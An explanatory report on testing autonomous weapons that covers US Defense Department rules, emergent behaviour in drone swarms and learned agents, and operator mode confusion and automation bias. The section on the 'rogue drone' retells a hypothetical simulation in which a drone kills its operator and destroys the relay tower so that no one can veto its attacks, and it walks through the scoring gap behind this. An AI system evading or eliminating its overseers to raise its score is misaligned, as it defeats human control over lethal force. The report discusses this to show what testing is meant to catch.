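# Emergent behaviour and operator misunderstanding in the testing of autonomous weapons

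## What autonomous weapons are and how they are tested before use

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once it has been activated. Navies have used some for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy and several others mount on warships, can detect an incoming missile with its own radar, classify it as a threat and open fire while the crew watches. Armed forces test weapons like this before giving them to military units for real use. Ordinary acceptance tests check whether the weapon hits its targets, survives heat and salt water, and runs long enough between repairs. These tests can miss failures caused by emergent behaviour or by operators misunderstanding the weapon.

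Emergent behaviour is unexpected behaviour that arises from interactions within or between systems and that nobody programmed. Suppose a navy buys twenty small armed patrol drones. Each follows two rules: keep fifty metres from the nearest neighbour, and turn towards whatever a neighbour has turned towards, since the neighbour has probably detected something. Both rules work in trials with two drones. With all twenty in the air, one swerves to keep its distance, the next drone's software treats the swerve as a detection and follows, and within a minute the whole group is flying towards a fishing boat that no drone had selected.

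The other is operator misunderstanding. Suppose a gun guarding an airfield has one mode in which it needs the operator's permission to fire and another in which it fires on its own. After a power cut it restarts in the second mode, and the only sign is a small icon that has changed colour. The operator sees the gun track a friendly drone and waits for a request for permission, but the gun, which has not malfunctioned, fires without one.

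Emergent behaviour and operator misunderstanding compound each other. An operator is unlikely to foresee behaviour that the designers did not, and an operator who misunderstands the weapon will be slow to notice when it starts doing something new.

### Definitions

The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. The definition above comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy that governs them in the US armed forces. This definition covers both weapons that an operator can override and weapons that nobody supervises. Phalanx in its automatic mode is autonomous even when a sailor is ready to stop it, because the gun can fire without any action by the sailor.

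A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier chooses a tank, locks the seeker on to it and fires, and the missile then steers itself. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find, track and rank targets and time the shot automatically, so long as a person decides which target to attack. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank, so a weapon set to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

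The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on intention. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, but the department classes them as semi-autonomous because crews use tactics that make it likely the chosen target will be the only one in view when the seeker switches on. The missiles keep that classification even though they can home in on a ship nobody chose if the crew misjudges the traffic around the target.

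The same directive defines failure to include human error, faulty human-machine interaction and unanticipated battlefield situations, along with malfunctions, coding errors and jamming, so a weapon can fail without breaking down. The drones and the airfield gun would both count. The department wants to limit unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It aims to keep that risk acceptable while the weapon still carries out its mission. It explicitly rejects the lowest possible risk as a goal, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

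Autonomy, which people often confuse with AI, concerns which task people have delegated to the machine; AI is one means of doing the task. Phalanx uses radar and fixed rules without AI, and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quotes an official who expects that some future autonomous weapons won't use AI either. Testers can at least read a written rule, whereas a learned model takes its logic from patterns in its training data, and, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), training it several times on the same data can produce different models. Emergent behaviour can also occur without learning, as it did in the patrol drones, which had two fixed rules.

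### From design to fielding

In the United States, three senior officials (the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They check that the design allows for human judgement over the use of force, that the weapon will stop or request new input if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, and that a test plan exists. This first review can catch a bad concept, but because the weapon has not yet been built, it cannot catch behaviour that appears only when the parts run together.

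Verification and validation begin during the weapon's development. Verification checks that the engineers have built the hardware and software to the specification, and validation checks that the result does the job its users need. Verification finds departures from the specification but not gaps in it, so each of the twenty patrol drones would pass. Such gaps are common with autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists incomplete, inconsistent, untestable, overly broad and overly narrow requirements among the main difficulties.

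Developmental testing takes place during design and development, to find faults and check that the system meets its requirements. Engineers can do much of it in simulation, repeat it cheaply and inspect the system's internals afterwards, so this is the best stage for catching bad interactions while they are still easy to fix. The September 2025 guidebook is non-binding advice for government test teams at this stage. It covers current policy, what makes autonomy hard to test, and the available methods, from simulation to run-time assurance (a simpler, trusted monitor that overrides the main controller when it is about to break a safety limit). An earlier Department of Defense (2025) guidebook, on AI-enabled systems generally, urges testers to examine emergent behaviour, human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (relying on a system as much as its reliability in that situation warrants) this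 early, partly because late discoveries lead to costly rework.

In developmental testing, testers often cannot inspect the internal workings of a learned component, so they do not know how it will perform in scenarios they have not tried. The operators in early trials also tend to be specialists who know the system well, so these trials do not reveal the confusion an ordinary crew would feel.

In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. This is the first stage at which observers have a fair chance of seeing a misleading display or a badly explained mode cause trouble. The 2024 manual governs this stage, and for learned components it also requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set must share no items with the training data and must include some examples unlike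 anything in it. A model that has only been fitted to its developers' data should do worse on this set. Because ranges, munitions and trained crews are expensive, operational tests are limited in number, and a behaviour that occurs once in several thousand runs will probably not appear in a few dozen.

Senior officials review the weapon a second time before fielding, when they have test results to examine. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research in this review. The officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that the training explains the limits of the weapon's autonomy, and that a monitoring regime is in place. The department appears to expect testing to miss some unintended behaviour, since it also requires testers to have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct any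 that appears in later operations.

Many weapons never go before these officials. Department of Defense policy exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against attacking missiles and other materiel. Non-lethal weapons that apply no physical force, such as jammers, are exempt when they act against materiel. A shipboard Phalanx would normally be exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that skip the review must still be tested, because the directive requires testing whatever route a weapon takes through procurement.

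Outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must keep watching for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Each new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states, such as a software update that alters the mode in which the airfield gun restarts, may send the whole system back to operational testing. The manual adds automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system or return to an earlier software version, and detection of data drift, in which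 real inputs gradually diverge from those the model learned on. Because fielded systems run for many more hours than tests do, monitoring can find behaviour too rare for any test budget to reveal, but it does so during real use and possibly through an accident.

Some programmes may not have planned for monitoring after deployment. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the auditors asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the weapons directive. The answers are still a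 poor sign, because monitoring after deployment has to catch whatever the earlier stages miss.

### What the rules require on the two risks

The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but gives no definition, method or standard for that analysis. The Department of Defense manual goes further. Operational testing of a learned model inside its weapon must characterise emergent behaviour, which presumably means establishing when it occurs and what it leads to. The test team must also document any unexpected or emergent behaviour it sees. Read literally, the manual requires characterisation only for systems that learn and change with their input data, so a surprise from fixed rules, such as the drones' pursuit of the fishing boat, need only be documented.

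The requirements concerning operators are more concrete. The directive calls for an interface that makes clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, gives feedback on the system's status, and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour across its operating envelope (the range of conditions in which it should perform as specified) and when it leaves that envelope. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome, which tests for both emergent behaviour and operator misunderstanding. The manual sets no pass mark for these evaluations, so a programme can comply fully without establishing how much understanding is enough.

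Rules elsewhere are mostly more general. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to it to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In practice, they need some knowledge of how the weapon behaves to do this. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI, which are worded much like the Pentagon's ethical principles, call for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

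The US manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, designers specify what counts as success and the system learns by trial and reward how to achieve it, sometimes in a way they would never have thought of. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces open-ended output that no tester can list in advance. One would expect these techniques to produce the most surprises. The directive and the department's general policy on operational testing still apply to weapons that use them, but their testers have to work without the manual's detailed procedures. Although it excludes generative AI, the manual lists hallucinations, a typical fault of generative models, among the things a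 test plan must account for.

### Where the rules stand now

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with modest changes. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, according to the official then in charge of the policy, it prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover early laboratory work. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war (the current administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no published revision has been found, so the department may be late or may have finished the update without releasing it. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego had warned in June against any revision that shortened testing.

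The memorandum requires the department to bring all its related guidance into line, including the manual, but it is unclear whether anyone has amended the December 2024 text. A separate clause required defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, by early October 2026. Those methods might eventually cover reinforcement learning and generative AI, which the manual excludes, though parts of them may stay classified. The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available without delay, so the excluded techniques are likely to spread before the testing methods are ready.

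The people doing the tests may also change. A plan of 30 September 2026 for a new autonomous-warfare command would give a Pentagon portfolio office for unmanned systems a leading part in developmental testing and a joint task force a leading part in operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The definitions are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a limited update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Testers would then have to cover the software that links sensors, planners and launchers as well as the munition, and a good share of unplanned interactions would probably start in those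 links.

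## Emergent behaviour: what it is and where it comes from

Testers who must document emergent behaviour first have to decide what counts as emergent. Under the Department of Defense manual's glossary, behaviour is emergent only if it is unexpected, is not explicitly programmed, and arises from "the interactions of simple components within a complex AI system".

Read strictly, this definition excludes many cases, including the patrol drones' pursuit of the fishing boat, which involved no AI. It also excludes two weapons from different contractors that disturb each other without belonging to one system. Components are not always simple either, since an image classifier may contain millions of adjustable numbers. The clause about programming is too broad for systems that learn, because it excludes almost nothing they do. Engineers do not write the rule a neural network uses to recognise a tank,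 even though they intend it to recognise tanks. A test team would do better to count interactions between systems as well as within them, and to ignore whether the parts are simple or use AI.

### Unexpected by whom?

Whether behaviour is "unexpected" depends more on the observer than on the system. Suppose two teams watch the patrol drones turn towards the fishing boat, and only one team had predicted this by simulating all twenty drones beforehand. If emergent behaviour has to be unexpected, the turn is emergent only for the other team. The chase would also stop being emergent once everyone had read the first report on it.

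Other definitions depend on predictability. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, use "emergent behaviour" for high-level behaviour that is hard to predict from the characteristics of a system's individual elements. One of their examples is a satellite telephone call in which both speakers keep talking at once and then falling silent at once. The signal delay and the habit of speaking when the other person pauses are each harmless alone, but together they spoil the conversation.

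People are components of that system, and the manual also counts the human as part of a weapon system when it tells testers to establish the system's purpose. Surprises that arise between operator and machine therefore count as emergent behaviour. Tate and Sparrow expect autonomous systems, alone or working with people, to be even more prone to unwanted emergence than purely human systems such as city traffic.

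Whether behaviour is hard to predict depends on who is predicting and with what tools. A test team can write down, before each trial, what it expects the system to do, and then count any departure from that record as a surprise, whoever is watching. The team can then run the system's parts separately under the same conditions. If the surprise disappears, the interaction between them probably caused it.

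### When emergence is wanted

Emergent behaviour can be useful. Ants dig elaborate nests without a plan, and designers of drone swarms count on a similar effect from many drones coordinating with one another. The Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* argues that individual drones in a swarm can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable and harder to defend against.

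Redundancy alone can make a swarm reliable even when each drone is not. If twenty drones search at random for a missile launcher, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of passing over it, the chance that all twenty miss it is 0.8 to the power of twenty, or about 1.2 per cent. Nobody can predict which drone will find the launcher, but the swarm will find it almost 99 per cent of the time. If each drone also steers away from ground that its neighbours have covered, the swarm can divide up the area more efficiently without any drone holding a map of the division, which is emergent behaviour that the designers want.

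The Lieber Institute concludes that critics and supporters of swarms can both be right, depending on the level at which they assess the system. Unintended engagements, though, have to be assessed at the level of the single drone as well. If one drone in a swarm of twenty strikes a fishing boat by mistake and the other nineteen complete the mission, the swarm could pass a test of mission reliability but fail a test of safety.

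### Weak emergence

Philosophers have tried to define emergence without relying on anyone's surprise. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposed that a property of a system is weakly emergent if someone who knew all the facts about the parts and their rules could derive it, but only by simulating the system step by step, because no formula gives the result directly. He called this form of emergence innocent because everything the system does still follows from its parts.

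Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates emergence with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. In the best known, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rule contains nothing about movement, yet one pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. There is no general method for predicting whether an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually die out.

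Critics reply that "only by simulation" is still a statement about what observers can work out. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes this objection and offers a reading of weak emergence as a fact about the system. Others have suggested treating emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation it takes to derive the behaviour. Testers may find this measure more useful than an answer to the metaphysical question, because a fault that shows up after ten simulated seconds with two drones takes much less computation to find than one that needs twenty drones and six simulated hours.

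If a weapon's behaviour is weakly emergent, testers can't find it by reading the code and testing the parts, and have to run the whole system. In defining weak emergence, Bedau also assumes that whoever runs the simulation has all the relevant facts. Weapon testers never do, because they can't know the exact weather, clutter and enemy of a future battle, so their simulations can't reveal behaviour that depends on the missing details.

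Whether behaviour is weakly emergent does not depend on whether it surprises people. Gliders no longer surprise anyone who knows the Game of Life, but they are still weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Behaviour that a single multiplication would have predicted is not weakly emergent, even if it surprises everyone involved.

### A book for 23 million dollars

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon offered the same book about the genetics of flies. The first seller's program set its price at about 0.998 times the second's, just low enough to be the cheapest. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed the listings and worked out the multipliers, guessed that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy one from the first if an order came in, with the 27 per cent margin covering the cost of doing so.

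If the second seller starts at an illustrative 100 dollars, the first program sets its price at 99.80 dollars. The second then sets 1.27 times that, or 126.75 dollars, and the first follows with 126.49 dollars. Each full round multiplies both prices by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.2675, so after *n* rounds the second seller's price is roughly 100 × 1.2675ⁿ dollars.

| Rounds completed | Second seller's price |
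|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | about $1,070 |
| 20 | about $11,400 |
| 30 | about $122,000 |
| 40 | about $1.3 million |
| 50 | about $14 million |
| 53 | about $28.5 million |

The calculated price passes 23 million dollars during the 53rd round. At one round a day, that takes less than eight weeks. The real listing also went above 23 million dollars before it fell back.

When each program is tested alone with a rival price of 100 dollars, the first returns 99.80 and the second returns 127. Each answer is what the seller asked for, and it stays the same as long as the rival price does. Testers could try every price from one cent to a thousand dollars and find no fault, because the direction of prices depends on the product of the two multipliers, which appears in neither program. Prices climb without limit if the product is above 1 and sink towards zero if it is below 1. A price ceiling in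 either program would have stopped the climb, but neither specification gave anyone a reason to add one.

This was an unplanned result of interaction, but it wasn't weak emergence, because anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted the whole course on paper. It isn't clearly emergence under the manual's definition either, because no complex AI system was involved. Still, neither seller could easily have tested for it without the other's rule. Armed forces have the same problem with an enemy's automated weapons, which they can't test alongside their own.

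### Surprises that are not emergent

A surprising result in a trial often comes from a single faulty component. Testers need to distinguish these faults from emergent ones because the repairs differ. A hot battery needs cooling and a badly trained classifier needs better data, but an emergent fault may require changing how components interact, even when each one works correctly on its own.

The US Army's Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a ten-day experiment in California's Mojave Desert in July 2026, produced many component failures. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops took part, that temperatures peaked at 50.5 degrees Celsius and that lithium-ion batteries struggled in the heat. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account, describes one Anduril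 drone landing because it overheated and other drones losing contact with their operators behind mountains. A soldier quoted in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) said Anduril's Bolt-M would overheat if he kept it in the air too long while searching for targets. Overheating doesn't depend on other drones, learned behaviour or operator confusion, so a single drone in a heated test chamber would probably show the same fault.

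The exercise is weak evidence for or against emergence. Sky News Arabia reports that soldiers flew the drones for limited periods and did not fully use their autonomy or AI tools. None of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said that their drones were connected to the Army's experimental command network, though in one unit a single operator controlled three drones linked by swarm software. Many of the interactions most likely to cause trouble may not have taken place.

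It was still difficult to sort the failures by cause. The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area, which made it hard for them to tell at once whether a problem was operator error, a malfunction or something else. One manufacturer disputed a soldier's account of a delay in its drone and attributed the wider difficulties partly to a lack of training time. The Army's test command, which concentrated on the network, compared soldiers' complaints with the system's digital logs to find the causes. Without such logs, a component failure, an emergent fault and a misunderstanding can look identical to people on the ground.

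An ordinary software error can be as startling as emergent behaviour. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed at the international date line during a Pacific crossing in February 2007. The aircraft lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications, apparently because part of the code could not handle the change of date. Engineers fixed the problem quickly. If that explanation is right, the cause was a single defect that could be reproduced on one aircraft. The distinction from emergent behaviour is not absolute, though, because the fault's spread from the date to the fuel system depended on how the aircraft's systems were connected.

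Misclassification outside the training data also starts in one component, when a model is given an image unlike those it was trained on and labels it wrongly. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which covers a report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a company's October 2020 demonstration of a targeting algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Testers can look for such errors by giving the model more varied images, without assembling the rest of the weapon.

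The consequences of a recognition error depend on whether testers find it. If soldiers know that a camera confuses trees with people, they can watch for the mistake. The same article describes a hypothetical infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, an error that never came up in testing. The soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting was over. A wrong label can also cause an emergent failure when several other components act on it.

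### The rogue drone that never flew

A badly specified objective produces a different kind of surprise, in which the system does what earns it a high score, but the score leaves out something its designers care about. The most famous military example is a simulation that was never run. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. In his account, the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When the designers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the operator's orders.

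The story spread around the world at the beginning of June. On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation and called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment", as Demarest reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton also corrected himself, saying that he had been describing a thought experiment the Air Force had never run, though he maintained that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

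Suppose, for illustration, that the drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if no operator can stop it. If the designers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, a drone that does so earns only 50, less than it would by obeying. But destroying the tower still carries no penalty, so the drone can earn 100 that way.

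The behaviour in the story doesn't require several parts to interact in an unforeseen way, and a careful reader of the scoring rule might spot the gap before any trial. A learning system would learn to attack the operator and the tower only if the simulator allowed those attacks and the system tried them often enough to learn that they raised its score.

Wood thinks the story illustrates the purpose of testing, though it provides no evidence about real drones. Increasingly autonomous systems may develop novel behaviour, some of it unwanted, and test teams run trials to find that behaviour before it can cause harm. A drone that attacked its operator in a trial would not pass the Pentagon's review. Wood also worries that if every reported failure brings public demands to cancel the project, developers will have a reason to report fewer failures.

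### Where the interactions come from

Emergent behaviour can arise from the interaction of components inside a single weapon. A patrol boat, for example, might have a tracker that drops a contact after one second without detecting it and opens a new track when it reappears. Its classifier needs five seconds of unbroken tracking to recognise a friendly vessel, and a third component raises the threat level wherever unidentified contacts keep appearing. All three work in calm water. But if a swell hides a friendly vessel for more than one second at a time, every four seconds, no track lasts long enough for the classifier to recognise it. The third component then registers repeated unidentified contacts in the same spot and raises the threat level. The patrol boat treats the friendly vessel as a suspected threat even though every component has met its specification.

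Finding the cause of such a failure takes longer than noticing it. Tate and Sparrow consider a targeting aid that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates about a certain threat. The sensors may not have detected it, the perception software may have mislabelled it, the reasoning software may have rated it unimportant, or the software that selects actions may not have selected a warning. Several of these may have happened at once. Tate and Sparrow conclude that testers will need new instruments to record what happens between these stages, and they expect some manufacturers to resist because the recordings could expose trade secrets.

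With several machines, the number of neighbours each one has can decide whether an error dies out. If each patrol drone near a false turn has a 30 per cent chance of copying it, a false turn in a trial with two drones leads on average to 0.3 further turns and goes no further. In a larger formation, each turning drone may have four neighbours that have not yet turned, so it sets off 1.2 more turns on average, and each of those sets off another 1.2. The error will often spread until few drones are left to copy it. The rule is the same in both trials, and testers could repeat the smaller one thousands of times without seeing a chase. As with the booksellers, the trouble begins when a multiplier goes above 1. Machines can also get in each other's way physically, as when two US Navy drone boats collided in a 2025 test.

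Even a system operating alone can behave in unexpected ways if its policy, the mapping from what it senses to what it does, is learned. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot by five rounds to nil. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, flying almost straight at the opponent and firing as the two aircraft closed. US Air Force rules bar pilots from using this attack in training because of the risk of collision. The agent had learned the tactic through reinforcement learning over a very large number of simulated fights, in which collisions harmed no one and the software supplied the opponent's exact position.

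It is debatable whether to call this emergence. The tactic came out of the scoring, the simulator and the practice opponents together, and changing any one of them might have removed it. It also arose partly because the objective did not require the agents to follow the pilots' safety rule. For learned systems these categories overlap, and testers may have to vary each ingredient in turn to find out which matters. In a conventional system, engineers can often work backwards from a dangerous state to trace how the system might reach it. This is little help with a deep-learning network because, as Tate and Sparrow point out, nobody can generally work out which inputs will make it produce a given output.

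The AlphaDogfight result is six years old, and comparable public accounts from military simulations in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The reason is more likely secrecy than a lack of surprising behaviour. If Wood is right about the incentives, developers also have little to gain from publishing such accounts.

The environment supplies combinations that designers left out. In the patrol-boat example, the swell broke a timing assumption that two components shared. Popular Science describes a camera, trained in the glare of a desert missile range, that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. The fog alone causes a misclassification, and emergence begins when other parts respond to the wrong label in ways that make matters worse. Other equipment is also part of the environment. Scouts in the Mojave told DefenseScoop that competing radio frequencies, wind and high ridges limited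 how far their drones could fly. The radio interference was an interaction between systems, but few engineers would call it emergent because crowded airwaves are a familiar problem.

An adversary can look for such combinations deliberately. Popular Science reports that researchers used tape to make the 3 on a 35 mph speed-limit sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. To disrupt the patrol drones, an enemy might need only a decoy that makes one drone swerve at the right moment, because the neighbouring drones would react to the swerve.

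A low failure rate is also less reassuring when an enemy can provoke the failure, because a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 random trials may appear every time once the enemy has learned how to trigger it. The manual therefore requires live-fire testing to include evasion (inputs designed to deceive the system), interrogation (querying the system for information) and the poisoning of its data. In the Mojave, the opposing force could choose its own tactics, and its jammers disturbed the drones' video until soldiers flew the drones out of range. But it had only ten days to learn how the drones behaved. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can keep looking for triggers long after the official tests end.

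## How operators come to misunderstand automated systems

An operator has to notice that a weapon is doing something unplanned before they can stop it. To notice, they need a mental model, or a working idea of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. People build these models from training, manuals and the machine's past behaviour, and the models leave out most of how the machine works. This usually does no harm, but the missing knowledge can matter when something goes wrong. For example, a driver can manage a car without knowing how fuel reaches the engine, but may need to know if the fuel line freezes.

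The operator of the airfield gun described earlier expected it to ask for permission before firing. Perhaps nobody had told him about the mode in which the gun fires on its own, so his mental model of the gun was incomplete. Or perhaps he knew about both modes but was wrong about which one the gun was in after the power cut. Training would correct an incomplete model, but an operator who mistakes the gun's current mode needs a clearer display. A correct model can also become wrong if a software update changes how the gun behaves and nobody tells the crew.

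Most of the evidence on such errors comes from pilots, plant operators and students using fairly predictable automation. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) argues that this evidence is still relevant to autonomous weapons, because users often can't tell an automated system from an autonomous one and may have very similar problems with both.

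### Modes that change by themselves

Mode confusion means acting on the belief that a system is in one operating mode when it is in another, as the airfield operator may have done. Pilots make similar mistakes. In an account published by NASA (2014), a pilot believed that the autopilot had locked on to the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway. It had not, and the pilot had to climb back to the proper path after the first officer spoke up. The pilot learned to trust the display of what the aircraft is doing over the memory of having pressed a button.

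An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect. Mode confusion often leads to one, but an operator who knows the mode can still be surprised. For example, a crew might order a patrol drone to hold its position, and it flies home because its battery has reached a reserve level the crew didn't know about. Emergent behaviour can surprise even an operator who fully understands the design.

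Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how airline pilots work with the flight management system, the computer that plans and flies an aircraft's route. They gathered pilots' experiences in service and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the system. They took the title of another paper from the question "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" This question rarely comes up with a simple machine, because the mode changes only when a person changes it, and a mode error is a lapse of memory. A flight management system also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude, so the pilot must track changes that nobody in the cockpit made, often from a few letters on a display.

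Likewise, no one put the airfield gun into the mode in which it fired. The burden on crews grows quickly as designers add modes. A weapon with three modes has up to six changes from one mode to another, and one with eight has up to 56, more than crews are likely to practise.

### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms that most later work uses. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is relying on it too little. Abuse is the automation of a task by designers or managers without due regard for the people who must work with the result, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 partly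 to an organisational factor, an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, is a form of misuse. It leads to errors of commission, in which the operator follows bad advice. For example, a targeting aid might label a lorry as a rocket launcher, and the operator might approve the strike even though the camera clearly shows that the lorry is carrying vegetables. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alert, as when a real launcher crosses the screen unlabelled and nobody reports it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation's warning about an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations. Such an operator exercises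 almost no judgement despite having full formal control.

Operators can also trust an automated system too little, often because of false alarms. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacking drones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless objects, and one contact in a thousand is an attack. A thousand contacts will then produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. The crew learns, correctly, that any given alarm is probably false. If it then switches the system off, it avoids about ten needless checks but loses its warning of the real attack. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's rejection of an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it does better than they do.

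Operators trust automation both too much and too little outside the laboratory. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, also starts from the finding that operators often make both errors. A commander who tells crews to be more sceptical of a weapon may therefore lead them to trust it too little.

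### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about supervising automation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which predates the Pentagon's directive by three decades. The paper deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works and reports no experiment. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and they leave operators with the tasks they could not think how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

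Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. A gunner who has not aimed by hand for a year may have to do so when the gun's radar fails. Bainbridge pointed out that operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades as well as dexterity. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and she worried that the plants depended on experience that the next generation of operators would never acquire.

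The operator also needs to know what is happening at that moment, which researchers call situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has been watching an automatic system has much less of this feel, and no time to acquire it if the system suddenly fails. For example, after four quiet hours, an air-defence operator might no longer know which friendly aircraft are in the air. If the gun then begins to track something, she might have ten seconds to decide whether to stop it.

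Vigilance experiments from around 1950 indicated that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

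Bainbridge's most serious objection was that the job of monitoring the computer may be impossible in principle. A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

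A gun defending a ship against missiles also works in seconds, so her argument applies to it fairly well. Unlike plant operators, weapon crews can rotate watches and hold exercises, and in combat they are more likely to have too much to watch than too little. But her reasoning about checking the computer holds whenever the weapon decides faster than its operator can, whether or not the operator is bored.

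### Experiments with students and pilots

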